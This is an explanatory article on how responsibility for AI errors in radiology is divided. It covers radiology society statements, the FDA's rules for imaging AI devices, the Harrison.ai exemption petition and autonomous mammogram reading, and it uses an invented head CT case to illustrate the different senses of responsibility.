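# Who answers for AI errors in radiology: society statements, device rules and the radiologist's final responsibility

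## How AI enters a radiology report, and what responsibility means

Radiology is the branch of medicine that diagnoses disease from images of the inside of the body, such as X-rays, computed tomography (CT) scans and mammograms. A radiologist is a physician who interprets those images and writes a report that other doctors act on. Radiology accounts for 76% of the 1,430 medical AI devices that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorized between September 1995 and December 2025, according to *Radiology dominates thirty years of FDA AI device approvals*, an article on the radiology news site AuntMinnie.

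AI software makes mistakes, as radiologists do, and some of those mistakes injure patients. In most current arrangements, a radiologist still signs the report, and professional societies and regulators mostly treat the software as an aid to the radiologist. People disagree about whether this puts responsibility in the right place, partly because "responsibility" can mean several different things.

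### From scan to signed report

Huang, Wittbrodt and colleagues (2025), in *Efficiency and Quality of Generative AI–Assisted Radiograph Reporting*, describe how scans are usually reported at Northwestern Medicine, a system of 12 hospitals. Images enter the patient's electronic record and pass to reporting software, where a radiologist views them, looks through the patient's history and documents an interpretation, typically by dictating it. Other clinicians then use the finalized report to decide on treatment. Scans wait in a worklist before the radiologist reads them, and on a busy night that wait can matter as much as the reading.

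In the United States, the main professional guidance on the radiology report is the American College of Radiology's *ACR Practice Parameter for Communication of Diagnostic Imaging Findings*. The College expects a physician to produce a final report after every examination, wherever it takes place, and treats that report as the definitive record of the result. A preliminary report may come first if doctors need to act at once. It will probably be incomplete, and if the final version differs significantly, the treating doctor should hear about the change as soon as possible. When a finding needs urgent action, the radiologist should make sure the news arrives, for instance by telephone, rather than rely on the usual channels. The doctor who ordered the scan shares responsibility for obtaining the result and acting on it.

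The College also bars staff who are not physicians from interpreting images, even in a draft that only a radiologist will see. It defines an interpretation by its content and the intellectual activity behind it, regardless of how the document is labeled. The College wrote this with technologists and other human staff in mind, and it fits newer AI tools awkwardly because an AI draft would also count as an interpretation under the same definition.

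### Where the software comes in

AI can act before the radiologist opens the scan. Triage software (CADt, in the FDA's shorthand) checks incoming scans for urgent findings and moves suspicious scans up the worklist. Chendeb El Rai, Far and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Across the Radiology Workflow*, cite a deployment in which the median time to detect bleeding inside the skull fell from 512 minutes to 19. They also warn that false alarms can make the people who receive them less attentive.

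A scan that the software fails to flag gets no such help. Huang and colleagues ran a system for flagging collapsed lungs on 97,651 X-rays in the background, so no clinician saw the alerts. It flagged 78 images, 56 of which showed a collapsed lung. Judged against the radiologists' final reports, it caught 24 of the 33 cases it should have caught. In eight of the nine it missed, the radiologist had called the finding small, suspected or uncertain, and human readers also most need help with such cases.

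During the reading, software can mark possible findings (CADe) or characterize them (CADx). *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology* (Brady, Allen and colleagues, 2024), a joint statement from five radiology societies, distinguishes two generations of these programs. For about 30 years, the programs looked for features that engineers had defined by hand, such as the shape or texture of a lesion. Deep learning systems instead learn the relevant features from large sets of example images.

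It also matters when the radiologist sees the software's marks. A concurrent reader displays them while the radiologist is looking at the scan. A second reader displays them only after the radiologist has looked, so at least the radiologist's first impression is independent of the software. AI can have a larger role in breast screening, where many programs have two radiologists read every mammogram. The retrospective study *Assessing artificial intelligence in breast screening with stratified results* evaluated AI in place of one of the two. If the software and the first radiologist agree, their result stands, and a second radiologist reads the images only if they disagree. No second radiologist therefore checks the mammogram when both miss a cancer.

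Newer systems draft the report itself. At Northwestern, software produced a draft within seconds of the scan, and radiologists checked and edited it, much as a senior doctor corrects a trainee's work. Across 11,980 X-rays, the average documentation time fell from 189 seconds to 160. Colleagues who reviewed a sample of reports, without knowing which had started as AI drafts, found no difference in clinical accuracy. The radiologists were not just signing the drafts, but made a median of about three edits for every ten words on chest images and about six on other images. That is reassuring about these radiologists, but we don't yet know how carefully people will edit once the drafts improve and the novelty wears off.

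Companies are developing commercial software that drafts radiology reports. *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* (2026), a company press release, describes software that drafts reports from the images, earlier scans and the patient's history. The designation does not allow the company to sell the product, which remains investigational. AuntMinnie's *FDA grants Aidoc Breakthrough Device Designation for chest x-ray AI* describes a similar tool for chest X-rays. Both companies stress that a radiologist gives the final approval. Some drafting programs do not process images and only summarize findings that a radiologist has already made. AuntMinnie's *LLMs in radiology may find opening in updated FDA guidance* distinguishes this use from direct image analysis.

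In autonomous reading, the AI issues a result without a physician looking at the scan first. In 2018, the FDA authorized a system that reads retinal photographs for diabetic eye disease in this way. Breast imaging followed in September 2026, according to The Next Web's *Vara wins world’s first CE mark for AI that clears mammograms alone* (2026), when the Berlin company Vara obtained European certification for software that reports clearly normal screening mammograms by itself. At least one radiologist still reads each of the remaining mammograms. A monitoring system tracks each site's cancer detection and recall rates, among other signals, and returns the site to full human reading if they move outside set limits. This monitoring can reveal a decline in performance, but it will not catch an individual cancer that the software has just reported as normal.

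Evidence for one of these uses does not automatically apply to another. The study that Vara presents as the foundation for its certificate covered 463,094 women and tested radiologists reading with AI support, not AI reading alone. *Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Interpretation in Diagnostic Radiology*, a systematic review of 21 studies, found AI most consistent as a supervised second reader or triage tool and weaker on subtle findings. It concludes that a negative AI result should not, on its own, rule out significant disease.

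### A small bleed on a head CT

An invented case illustrates the differences. A 71-year-old woman who takes a blood thinner falls at home and hits her head. She arrives at the emergency department in the evening, awake and talking, and the physician orders a CT scan. It shows a thin rim of blood between the skull and the brain, a few millimeters deep and easy to overlook. With a prompt and correct report, her doctors would reverse the blood thinner and watch her closely, but they don't get one. The bleed grows overnight, and she survives with permanent brain damage. The hospital employs the radiologist on duty and bought its software from an outside manufacturer.

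The bleed and the injury stay the same in all four versions of the story.

| Version | What the software does | What the radiologist does |
|---|---|---|
| The unflagged scan | Does not flag the scan as urgent | Reads it correctly, five hours later |
| The double miss | Leaves the bleed unmarked | Overlooks it and signs a normal report |
| The dismissed mark | Marks the bleed | Takes the mark for a false alarm and signs a normal report |
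| The unread scan | Reports the scan as normal | Never sees it |

The version in which no radiologist reads the scan is the most speculative, since Vara's certificate covers organized breast screening and excludes diagnostic work of this kind. It is still worth including because the other three versions depend on a radiologist.

### Five senses of "responsible"

*Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) follows the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart in separating four senses of "responsibility". Someone may have caused the harm, may have had a duty to prevent it, may deserve moral blame for it, or may owe a legal penalty or compensation. *AI in Radiology* (Contaldo, Pasceri and colleagues, 2024) highlights a fifth sense, the requirement to explain what happened, and calls it "accountability". Porter and colleagues use that word for being open to blame, so "having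 to explain" is less ambiguous.

**Having caused the harm.** Porter and colleagues suggest that a cause is a necessary element in a set of conditions that together suffice for the outcome. By this test, an outcome can have many causes, and software can be one as easily as a person can. In the double miss, the radiologist's oversight is a cause, and so is the software's miss if a mark would have made him look again. With the unflagged scan, it is harder to tell whether the missing flag caused the delay, because the patient might have waited just as long in a hospital with no triage software. But flagged scans now jump ahead of hers, and the staff may take the missing flag as a sign that she can wait.

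Responsibility can mean holding a duty, and duties attach to roles. The radiologist must read competently, the emergency physician must follow up the result, the hospital must run a safe department, and the manufacturer must test its product and disclose its limits. Software has tasks but no duties, because it is neither a legal person nor, on this account, a moral agent. Porter and colleagues add that an assigned duty is reasonable if it is clear, suited to its context, achievable with the support available, and compatible with the person's other duties. An instruction to check every AI output thoroughly while clearing the worklist at twice the old speed would fail the last two criteria.

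A person who causes harm is **morally blameworthy** only if they had a real choice to act otherwise, could have foreseen the consequences, and fell short of a moral standard. A radiologist who studies a scan carefully and misses a bleed that most colleagues would also have missed has caused harm, and had a duty to find it, yet may deserve no blame. A radiologist who misses it after glancing at the scan for ten seconds because the software marked nothing is more likely to deserve blame.

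**Owing damages.** Here the law decides, and it offers several routes.

- Negligence is the usual one. The patient must show that the defendant owed her a duty of care and breached it, that the breach caused her injury, and that the injury falls within the scope of the duty.
- The standard of care is the yardstick for breach: the conduct that the law expects of a reasonably competent professional in the same position.
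- Vicarious liability makes an employer pay for an employee's negligence, even if the employer did nothing wrong itself.
- Product liability makes a manufacturer pay for harm from a defective product. The defect may lie in the design, the manufacture or the warnings.

A professional guideline does not determine the standard of care. The American College of Radiology states that its practice parameters are educational and should not serve as a legal standard, but courts decide for themselves whether to use them as one. The College notes that the Iowa Supreme Court declined in 2013 to treat one of the College's technical standards as a national rule on who may perform a procedure. In an Arizona appeal, however, a concurring opinion described such documents as useful in determining what a doctor owed the patient.

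People may **have to explain** a decision even when they have done nothing wrong. Contaldo and colleagues hold that a physician who disregards the software's prediction must be able to show that the decision was rational and met the standard of a competent practitioner. In the example of the dismissed mark, the radiologist might have a good answer: the software had marked harmless calcium as blood a dozen times that week. If he has no answer, he may be blamed and then held liable for damages.

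These senses of responsibility can apply to different parties in a single case. Suppose that, in the version with the unflagged scan, a hospital manager had read the manufacturer's warning that the software often misses thin bleeds, but still told staff that scans without a flag could wait until morning. The software's failure is one cause of the injury. The emergency physician had a duty to follow up on the result. The manager deserves most of the blame, and the hospital, as the manager's employer, owes the damages. The family will probably direct its first questions to the radiologist, who signed a correct report five hours late.

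The four versions also separate control from nearness to the patient, which usually go together. Control is the practical ability to prevent the error, and nearness means being the last person between the software and the patient's care. When the radiologist dismisses a correct mark, he has both, and few people would object to holding him responsible. When the scan sits unflagged, he is still the nearest reader, but he had little chance to prevent the delay. In the double miss, how much control he has depends on how well a person can find what the software missed. With the unread scan he has neither, so responsibility has to rest with someone else or with nobody.

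Contaldo and colleagues place primary responsibility for medical errors with the physician, while conceding that radiologists answer for the AI's advice "with only limited control over its output". Critics call a person in that position a "moral crumple zone" when the burden is blame and a "liability sink" when it is damages. These critics and the defenders of physician review disagree mainly about whether final responsibility depends on control or only on closeness to the patient.

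## The societies' position: the 2019 and 2024 statements

The radiology societies are the most prominent defenders of physician review, and they set out their views on AI in two joint statements, in 2019 and 2024. The statements extend responsibility for the software beyond the radiologist, but they leave open much of what an injured patient's lawyer would want to know.

### Two claims from 2019

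Seven North American and European societies issued the 2019 statement, which Geis, Brady and colleagues (2019) condense in *Ethics of artificial intelligence in radiology*. The seven included the American College of Radiology (ACR), the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA), the European Society of Radiology (ESR) and the Canadian Association of Radiologists (CAR). Patient advocates, lawyers and a philosophy professor helped write it. The societies released a 34-page draft for comment, as AuntMinnieEurope reported in *Ethical AI in radiology is focus of draft statement* (2019), and published the final version in October 2019.

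The societies write that ultimate responsibility for the AI lies with its "human designers and operators", while radiologists "will remain ultimately responsible for patient care".

Responsibility for the AI covers how people build, test, install and run it, while responsibility for patient care covers reading the scan competently and getting the right result to the treating doctor. A radiologist can owe the patient a competent reading without also answering for the data on which a company trained its software. In the head CT example where the software and the radiologist both miss the bleed, the radiologist failed in his duty to look. If the manufacturer never tested its product on thin bleeds, it failed too, and nothing in the 2019 wording excuses it because the radiologist also failed. "Ultimately" suggests that he makes the final decision about the patient's scan, but he can do so without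 being the only person who has to answer for it.

The 2019 statement's abstract has "designers and operators", but its key points and conclusion have "designers or operators". "And" means that the people who made the software always keep a share of the responsibility, whereas "or" could let a manufacturer argue that the hospital took on all of it at installation. The summary also leaves "operator" undefined, which could mean the radiologist, the hospital or the staff who maintain the system. The inconsistency is probably careless rather than a hidden compromise. When Brady and colleagues restated the 2019 messages in the 2024 statement, they used "and". They also left the sentence about radiologists out of their list.

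Geis and colleagues are unsure who should pay for harm. They want developers held to the same "do no harm" standard as physicians. That standard is less severe than it sounds, because it is an ethical maxim, and under negligence law a developer judged like a physician would owe nothing for careful work that went wrong. The societies describe legal responsibility as "still in flux" because, after an injury, it may be hard to tell how much of the harm came from the data, the algorithm or the way people used it. They expect different liability models to emerge for different settings. They also ask how far physicians can delegate diagnosis to a machine without increasing their own malpractice risk, but do not answer.

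The societies also say that everyone involved at any stage of an AI product's life must understand it deeply. That duty looks hard to fulfill, because a few paragraphs later they describe deep learning models, with well over 100 million parameters, as virtually incomprehensible. In practice, they suggest settling for measures of how consistent the results are and a mechanism that stops the software and alerts people when its outputs change or its certainty drops. A radiologist could reasonably be expected to know when a tool tends to fail, but it may be impossible for anyone to know why it failed on a particular scan.

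### Liability and supervision in 2024

Five societies back the 2024 statement: the ACR, RSNA, ESR and CAR, which also backed the 2019 statement, and the Royal Australian and New Zealand College of Radiologists (RANZCR). Their governing bodies reviewed and formally endorsed the text before five journals published it, so it carries more institutional weight than an ordinary article by the same eleven authors.

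Its main sentence on liability starts from the traditional position that clinicians answer for care that falls below an acceptable standard. Where AI is involved, Brady and colleagues write, accountability and liability "may extend to the developer" and to the hospital or practice that put the system into use, as well as to the clinician. They don't say how liability would be divided, and "may" could be a prediction about courts or a view about what is fair. The sentence also applies only where someone has failed to meet the standard of care, so the statement offers little help with the example of the unflagged scan, in which perhaps nobody breached a standard. In their advice to purchasers, Brady and colleagues also list lower malpractice liability among the possible benefits of buying AI, but they don't explain how it would come about.

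The societies are also tentative about supervision. They ask regulators to draw clear boundaries between advisory, semi-automated and automated systems, and to require deeper evidence as autonomy increases. Even a finding that a scan is normal can have dramatic consequences for a patient, and they "suspect" that such decisions will need human co-supervision "for some time". Less than three years after that forecast, Vara obtained its European certificate for software that clears normal mammograms on its own. One certificate for one kind of screening does not refute the forecast, but it shows why a position that depends on the state of the technology needs regular revision.

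The most useful part of the statement for assigning responsibility is a framework for purchasers. Brady and colleagues ask them to consider, for each kind of error:

- how often the software makes it (frequency)
- how likely people are to notice it (detectability)
- how likely they are to correct it once they notice (correctability)
- what happens to patients if they don't (impact).

The authors give no formula, but the natural one is

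expected harm per scan = *f* × (1 − *d* × *c*) × *h*

where *f* is the error rate, *d* the chance that someone notices an error, *c* the chance that a noticed error gets corrected, and *h* the average harm from an error that gets through. Suppose, with invented numbers, that software errs on 2% of scans, radiologists notice 90% of the errors, and they correct 95% of those. Then 29 errors per 10,000 scans reach patients. If radiologists notice only half of the errors, the number rises to 105, although the software is no worse.

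It therefore matters a great deal whether errors can be detected, and that depends on the readers and their working conditions as well as on the product. It can also change after the purchase. Brady and colleagues warn that radiologists who rely on a tool may lose the skill to do the task without it, which is a particular problem if the hospital expects them to take over when the tool fails. A hospital that follows this framework has to ask whether its staff can catch the errors. If it buys the software knowing that they probably can't, it is hard to see why the radiologist on duty should bear all the responsibility.

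### Do users catch the failures?

In their section on monitoring, Brady and colleagues write that almost all approved models support the radiologist's interpretation without replacing it, and that failures in individual patients "are typically identified by the user before radiological reports are finalized". They cite no study for this second claim. They infer it from the workflow, reasoning that because a radiologist looks at every scan, the radiologist will see when the software is wrong.

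The 2024 statement's account of automation bias gives reasons to doubt that radiologists will reliably catch AI errors. According to the statement, if the software is right most of the time, radiologists may stop verifying its output or come to trust it over their own judgment. Fatigue and staff shortages can make this worse, and the statement describes burnout and high workloads as ubiquitous in radiology. It also cites an experiment in which wrong suggestions misled even the most experienced mammogram readers. Geis and colleagues had already warned in 2019 that fast reading makes people more likely to overlook a tool's failure. More careful reading would not solve another problem they raised, that software may rely on features too subtle for a person to see.

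The two passages do not flatly contradict each other, because "typically" allows for exceptions and the optimistic sentence is mainly there to explain why autonomous software will need stricter monitoring. Its claim is more plausible for some errors than for others. A false mark shows the radiologist where to check for blood, but a missed bleed gives no such cue. When triage software fails to flag a scan, the radiologist may well notice before signing the report, but by then the patient has waited. The sentence covers both diagnostic and triage software, and it seems too strong for either unless someone has measured how often users notice errors.

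It would be hard to measure with common monitoring methods. Brady and colleagues suggest comparing the software's output with the radiologist's final report, as a substitute for the truth about the patient. They concede that this substitute may be weaker than the labels in formal validation studies. The ACR's new quality registry, Assess-AI, similarly measures agreement between AI outputs and labels drawn from radiology reports, and hospitals can then investigate the disagreements (ACR, 2026). In a double miss, the scan is recorded as normal by both the software and the radiologist, so there is no disagreement to investigate, and the case counts as a success for the software unless someone later learns what happened to the patient.

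This also blurs the line that the 2024 statement draws between augmentative AI, with which a radiologist collaborates, and autonomous AI. For autonomous systems, the societies want continuous monitoring, staff who can recognize failures, and a simple way to switch the software off. They acknowledge that monitoring after the fact lets errors continue until enough data have accumulated to reveal them, but do not specify who answers to the patients harmed in the meantime. But a radiologist who signs what the software suggests without really checking it has turned an augmentative system into something close to an autonomous one, with the radiologist's own name on the report. *Beyond Automation*, a paper on medical responsibility, similarly warns that a clinician cannot meaningfully supervise a system without enough time, information, authority and independence.

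### The case for final responsibility

Despite these problems, there is a good case for keeping one physician responsible for the final report, partly because patients and doctors need to know whom to ask. If a hospital, a manufacturer and a radiologist each answered for a share of the reading, a treating doctor with doubts about a result would not know whom to call, and each party could blame the others after an injury. AuntMinnie's *Replacing radiologists doesn’t remove risk*, an opinion piece, applies this argument to hospitals that might do without radiologists. Responsibility there would become diffuse, and vendors already disclaim responsibility for diagnoses. The argument is strongest for the duties to read the scan and explain the result. It is weaker on who owes damages, because one person can be the patient's point of contact while several parties share the damages.

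The radiologist may also have information that the software lacks. Brady and colleagues argue that people understand context, so they are more likely to notice when an output makes no sense for a particular patient. In the head CT example, a radiologist who knows that the woman fell and takes a blood thinner can look harder for a thin bleed. This advantage is shrinking, since some newer drafting tools already use earlier scans and the patient's history, but a radiologist can still call the emergency physician and ask what the record leaves out.

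Under ACR's *Model Legislative Language* (2024), a draft law for legislators to adopt, the physician who uses imaging AI keeps the power to amend or overrule its output, and neither the hospital nor anyone else may press for a different judgment. This authority goes naturally with responsibility. A radiologist who answers personally for each report has a strong ground for refusing if a manager wants AI drafts accepted unread to clear the worklist. Equally, a hospital that takes away the time or freedom to disagree weakens its claim that the radiologist should answer for the result.

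Finally, responsibility gives people a reason to stay alert. Brady and colleagues note that feeling less personally accountable can worsen the problems of relying too much or too little on AI. A radiologist who expects to explain a missed bleed will presumably look more carefully than one who expects the manufacturer to explain it. But the threat of blame cannot help radiologists see what a competent reader would miss anyway, and it may lead them to order unnecessary follow-up scans to protect themselves.

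### Is the profession protecting itself?

An obvious objection to the ACR's draft law is that radiologists are defending their own jobs. Under the draft, only licensed physicians who could interpret the images unaided would be allowed to use imaging AI, and one of them would have to validate all relevant output before anyone made a decision about care. This would rule out autonomous systems, however accurate, and a clinic with no access to such a physician could not use the software at all. The College was already cautious in 2020, when it and the RSNA told the FDA that autonomous AI in radiology was not yet safe, according to Diagnostic Imaging's *Radiology Leaders Urge Proceeding with Caution with Autonomous AI* (2020).

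Some radiologists would give up part of the role. At RSNA's 2025 meeting, the chest radiologist Saurabh Jha compared AI reading of chest X-rays to automated blood counts, which pathologists do not recheck one by one, as Carey reports in *Is AI ready for autonomous reads of chest x-rays?* In an informal RSNA poll, 31.6% of respondents sided with Jha's case for autonomous reading. The other 68.4% agreed with Warren Gefter, another radiologist, that current models are not accurate or reliable enough. Respondents were self-selected, so the poll shows that radiologists disagree but not in what proportion.

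Defenders reply that the alternative to a radiologist may be an untrained person with a computer. At the European Congress of Radiology in March 2026, the speaker Gleeson pointed to reports of harm from physician associates in the UK, who have less training than the doctors they work alongside. He was concerned that other people could end up using AI with no national training body, exam, audit or quality control behind them (AuntMinnieEurope, 2026). This is a good argument for training and auditing whoever uses the software, but it does not establish that the user must always be a radiologist, and it has little bearing on software that nobody needs to operate.

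Financial self-interest does not seem to fully explain the societies' position, because they accept that clinicians remain answerable. A profession that cared only about its income would presumably want to keep the work and pass the liability to manufacturers. Several of the 2024 statement's authors also disclosed ties to AI companies, so their financial interests do not all favor keeping software out. Patients may also want clinicians to stay involved. In a poll that the UK's Royal College of Radiologists commissioned, 80% of respondents supported AI in radiology in some capacity, provided that there was enough clinical oversight.

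The societies may still be acting out of self-interest, but their motive matters less than whether the review works. The requirement is worth having if radiologists catch errors that would otherwise reach patients, even if it also protects their jobs, but it would be hard to defend on safety grounds for tasks where they catch hardly any.

### What the societies have decided since

The ACR adopted its own rules for practices that use AI at its 2026 annual meeting in Washington, where its Council approved the *ACR–SIIM Practice Parameter for Imaging Artificial Intelligence*, written with the Society for Imaging Informatics in Medicine (SIIM). The vote took place in the week before May 13 (SIIM, 2026). Parameters that the Council approves normally take effect on October 1 of the same year.

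In the version that went to the Council, the ACR says the user of an AI product should be a licensed physician who could perform the same service without it and is trained to judge whether its output is valid. That physician should understand what data the product needs, what it is for, where it tends to fail, and how the frequency of a disease among the patients affects the results. When a disease is rare, even accurate software produces many false alarms for each real case, and a radiologist who doesn't know this may trust the software's marks too much. The ACR advises against storing AI outputs permanently or passing them on unless such a physician has incorporated them into the report.

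The practice itself should set up a governance group that includes an imaging physician, test each product on local data, watch for declining performance, log when users accept or override the output, and decide who has the authority to take a product offline. A hospital that bought triage software and never checked how it performed on its own patients would fall short of the parameter even if every radiologist there followed it.

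The College holds that practices and their physician users both ultimately bear responsibility for care that involves AI. It treats the practice as liable, not just possibly liable as in the 2024 statement, and no longer includes the developer. It says manufacturers should supply documentation and warn customers about new versions, but only encourages them to provide confidence scores or details of performance in different patient groups. In the United States, a practice may itself be a group of radiologists, in which case both responsibilities fall on the profession. Of all the societies' texts, this one comes closest to supporting the charge that radiologists take the blame for other people's errors.

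The College wrote the parameter for imaging practices and has no power over manufacturers' liability, so the omission does not imply that manufacturers owe nothing. The parameter also includes the College's usual warning against treating such documents as a legal standard of care. ACR's *Radiologists Will Adapt* states that all FDA-cleared AI except a program for diabetic eye disease requires a human to stay in the loop and take responsibility for the patient's care. But a condition of use can require a person to look at the scan without making that person liable for every error.

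European radiologists put more emphasis on shared duties. The ESR's recommendations on the EU AI Act, set out in *Guiding AI in radiology* (Kotter, Akinci D’Antonoli and colleagues, 2025), present human oversight as a way to safeguard clinical decisions and prevent automation bias. This is difficult because automation bias is one of the main things that can undermine oversight. *AI medical device post-market surveillance regulations* (Cuocolo, Bernardini and colleagues, 2025) describes the safety of AI devices already in use as a shared responsibility, to which radiologists contribute by monitoring the devices and reporting problems. On this view, radiologists have work to do beyond the individual report, but they are not the only safeguard.

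The Royal College of Radiologists (RCR) has been the most willing to reopen the question of who is liable. Some of its members believe that clinicians will always keep some responsibility, however much the AI does, but *Regulating the use of AI in healthcare* (2026) acknowledges that it is unclear what this would mean in practice. The RCR lists several alternatives, including joint liability for the manufacturer and the hospital body, and sole liability for the manufacturer when its software works autonomously. It does not choose between them, but wants a national deliberation involving industry, regulators, clinicians and patients, which should also consider cases where failing to use AI counts as malpractice. In *Expert clinicians must be at the forefront of AI healthcare revolution*, a joint statement with medical physicists and radiographers, the RCR also asks for protected time and a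 properly resourced workforce as conditions of safety.

In the 2024 joint statement, the societies expected AI to need human supervision "for some time". RANZCR (2024) went further later that year, insisting that professionals must remain involved in decisions no matter how advanced the AI becomes. Outside radiology, the Royal Australasian College of Physicians (RACP) sounds more worried about the consequences, warning in *Doctors left exposed as AI outpaces legal protections* that doctors risk "sole legal liability" if AI tools cause harm. In Canada, the CAR has called for oversight of AI through a national network, which would at least give radiologists somewhere to turn when a product fails in many hospitals at once.

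## The American regulator's position: imaging AI as an aid to a reader

Radiology societies can only advise, but a company needs the FDA's permission to sell imaging software in the United States. The FDA judges the software against its intended use, meaning what the manufacturer says it is for. The four main types of software that interpret scans are intended to help a clinician who also looks at the images.

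Congress exempted some decision-support software from the device rules in 2016, but not software that analyzes medical images, according to *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Cooley. The FDA sorts devices into three classes by risk. Class III devices need full premarket approval. Class II devices must meet the special controls for their type, and the company usually files a 510(k), in which it argues that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. All four types are now in class II. Several kinds of detection software started in class III, and the FDA moved them to class II with *Radiology Devices; Reclassification of Medical Image Analyzers* (2020).

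### Four types of software

The current rules are in eCFR's *Subpart B—Diagnostic Devices*, part of the government's online edition of federal regulations.

| Type | What the software may do | What it leaves to the clinician | Evidence for clearance |
|---|---|---|---|
| CADx (§ 892.2060) | Characterize lesions that might be cancer | Diagnosis and decisions about treatment | Readers perform better with it; standalone accuracy |
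| CADe (§ 892.2070) | Mark parts of an image that may be abnormal | A qualified radiologist's full review, and any diagnosis | Readers perform better with it; standalone accuracy |
| CADt (§ 892.2080) | Alert clinicians to urgent scans | Finding the abnormality; reading every scan in the queue | Effective triage, such as faster review; standalone accuracy |
| CADe/x (§ 892.2090) | Find, locate and characterize fractures, lesions and other findings | A complete review that also draws on the patient's history | Readers like the intended users perform better with it; standalone accuracy |

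Triage software can warn that a head CT looks urgent, but it can't show where the blood is, so whoever responds to the alert still has to find it. The FDA created this category in 2018 for ContaCT, a Viz.ai product. The agency's *Classification of the Radiological Computer Aided Triage and Notification Software* (2020) lists the risks, including that clinicians might treat the alert as a diagnosis. Two others closely match the example of the unflagged head CT. The software may fail to prioritize a scan that shows disease, and its alerts for some patients may push others down the queue. The FDA addresses all of these risks with testing and labeling requirements.

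Individual products carry similar wording. Overjet PARL Assist, which looks for dark areas around the roots of teeth on dental X-rays, is "intended to aid dentists in the detection of periapical radiolucency". Its manufacturer adds that the software should not be "solely relied upon to make or confirm a diagnosis", according to the FDA summary republished by Innolitics. The FDA's order gives triage products a common description as software "intended to aid in prioritization and triage of radiological medical images". One such product is Harrison.ai's Annalise Enterprise, which the FDA cleared on March 3, 2026. Innolitics' *K253818* (2026) describes a test in which Harrison.ai ran the software on past CT scans from five US hospital network sites and compared the output with a reference standard.

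### Why the label follows from the evidence

To show that software helps readers, companies often run a multi-reader multi-case study, in which several radiologists interpret the same scans with and without the software and the company compares their accuracy. The main test of RevealAI-Lung, a CADx product, was a study of this kind. According to Innolitics, the radiologist finds a nodule on a lung CT, then weighs the software's score together with known risk factors and clinical guidelines. Improved accuracy in such a study shows how radiologists perform with the score, but not what would happen to patients if the software read the scan alone, so the result can't support a label for that use.

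The standalone tests measure the software without a reader, but a good score on them is not enough to justify using the software that way. Under the CADe/x rule, companies may add scans from important groups of patients, which makes the test more informative about those groups but less like routine practice. The software may also make errors on different patients than a radiologist would, with different consequences. A company that wants to sell an autonomous device has to produce evidence for autonomous use.

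Clearance shows that radiologists performed better with the software than without it in a test. Even for the software's intended use, it does not show that they catch the software's errors, and this limitation matters for responsibility. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a test set contains 100 cancers and the software marks 85 of them. Reading alone, radiologists find 70 of those 85 and 10 of the other 15. With the software, they find 80 of the 85 but only 7 of the other 15, because they search less carefully where they see no mark. Their total rises from 80 to 87, so patients as a group are better off, but the radiologists have become worse at catching the cancers the software misses. The special controls require results broken down by factors such as lesion type, disease stage and equipment, but they do not explicitly require results on the cases the software got wrong.

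The evidence also depends on people following the instructions. For detection and diagnostic software, the label has to describe the intended reading protocol, for example whether the radiologist looks at the scan before the software's marks appear. The study results may no longer apply if a hospital shows the marks from the start when the company tested them as a second look, or if it expects radiologists to read much faster than the readers in the study did.

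### What a label does not do

A device's label mainly restricts the company that makes it. AuntMinnie's *FDA hits RadLogics with warning letter* reports that the FDA had cleared RadLogics' AlphaPoint software to help professionals analyze chest CT images, but specified that it was "not intended to be the primary interpretation". The agency later objected that the company's performance claims went beyond that clearance, and called the product "adulterated" and "misbranded".

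The FDA regulates devices and has no comparable power over the radiologist. It leaves the practice of medicine mostly to the states, which license physicians. A physician may generally use a legally marketed device for a purpose not on its label. The FDA doesn't set staffing levels or decide how many scans a radiologist must read in a shift. It can require a company to write that the software does not replace a qualified radiologist's review, but it can't ensure that the hospital leaves enough time for that review. The safety of an adjunctive device therefore depends partly on working conditions that the FDA does not control.

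Neither the FDA nor a device's label determines who pays an injured patient. If the radiologist and the software both miss a bleed, a court can learn from the label how the manufacturer meant people to use the product, but the court decides how much weight to give that. Clearance can also affect lawsuits against manufacturers.

### The Harrison.ai petition

In October 2025, Harrison.ai asked the FDA to waive much of its premarket review. The FDA's parent department had already proposed lifting 510(k) review for some AI software in January 2021, in the last days of the first Trump administration. AuntMinnie's *Biden administration nixes FDA plan to lift reviews of AI software* reports that the Biden administration dropped the plan, and that officials wrote that they had found no evidence that the department had consulted the FDA.

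Harrison.ai filed its petition on October 22, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA denies exemption request for radiology AI devices*. The petition covered all four device types, but only certain product codes, the FDA's finer categories within each type, according to the FDA's notice in the Federal Register (2025). A company with one earlier clearance could have launched further products without a new 510(k). For triage software, the earlier clearance had to be for triage, while for the other three types a clearance in any of them would have been enough. In return, companies would have had to monitor their products after sale, be more open about them and sell only to sites with a training program. The existing special controls would have stayed in force, but the FDA would no longer have checked compliance before each product went on sale.

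In *Closing the AI Innovation Gap*, a post on its website, Harrison.ai estimates that AI assists with about 1% of diagnostic radiology tasks in the United States, far less than in Europe or the Asia-Pacific region. It also cites a projected shortage of up to 42,000 radiologists by 2033. In rural areas, chest X-rays taken at night may wait a long time to be read. These figures come from an interested party, but its point that delay also harms patients is fair. Patients whose cancer is missed because a useful product is still under review will probably never know that this was the reason.

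In its comments of February 24, 2026, the American College of Radiology (2026) did not reject the petition outright but proposed ten changes in case the FDA decided to grant it, including a public summary for each exempted product and compulsory participation in an independent registry. It also reported its members' worry that the exemption would move responsibility for safety from the regulator and the manufacturer to sites and end users, who receive no dedicated payment for checking that AI works as intended. Large institutions might absorb the cost of these checks, while small and community practices would have to rely on the manufacturer's assurances.

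This worry is about the duty to make sure that the software is safe, which is separate from liability for damages. The College accepted that an exemption would not directly change who is liable, but thought that courts or institutions might interpret the standard of care differently as a result. Its concern also applies, less strongly, to the present system, because FDA clearance brings no funding for the local testing and monitoring that the College's practice parameter expects.

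The RSNA opposed the exemption as inadequate and potentially harmful. Carey reports in *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments* that most of the more than 45 commenters also opposed it. If the FDA had not answered within 180 days of receiving the petition, the law would have treated the petition as granted. The FDA denied it in a 16-page letter dated April 1, 2026, less than three weeks before the deadline.

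The agency objected mainly that one clearance shows little about a company's next product. Testing software that finds possible lesions differs from testing software that scores a lesion the radiologist has already found, and a company may do one well and the other badly. As evidence, the FDA looked at every 510(k) it had cleared under one product code over several years. It had put each one on hold at some point, partly because of deficiencies in the performance testing or its results, even though many of the companies had an earlier clearance.

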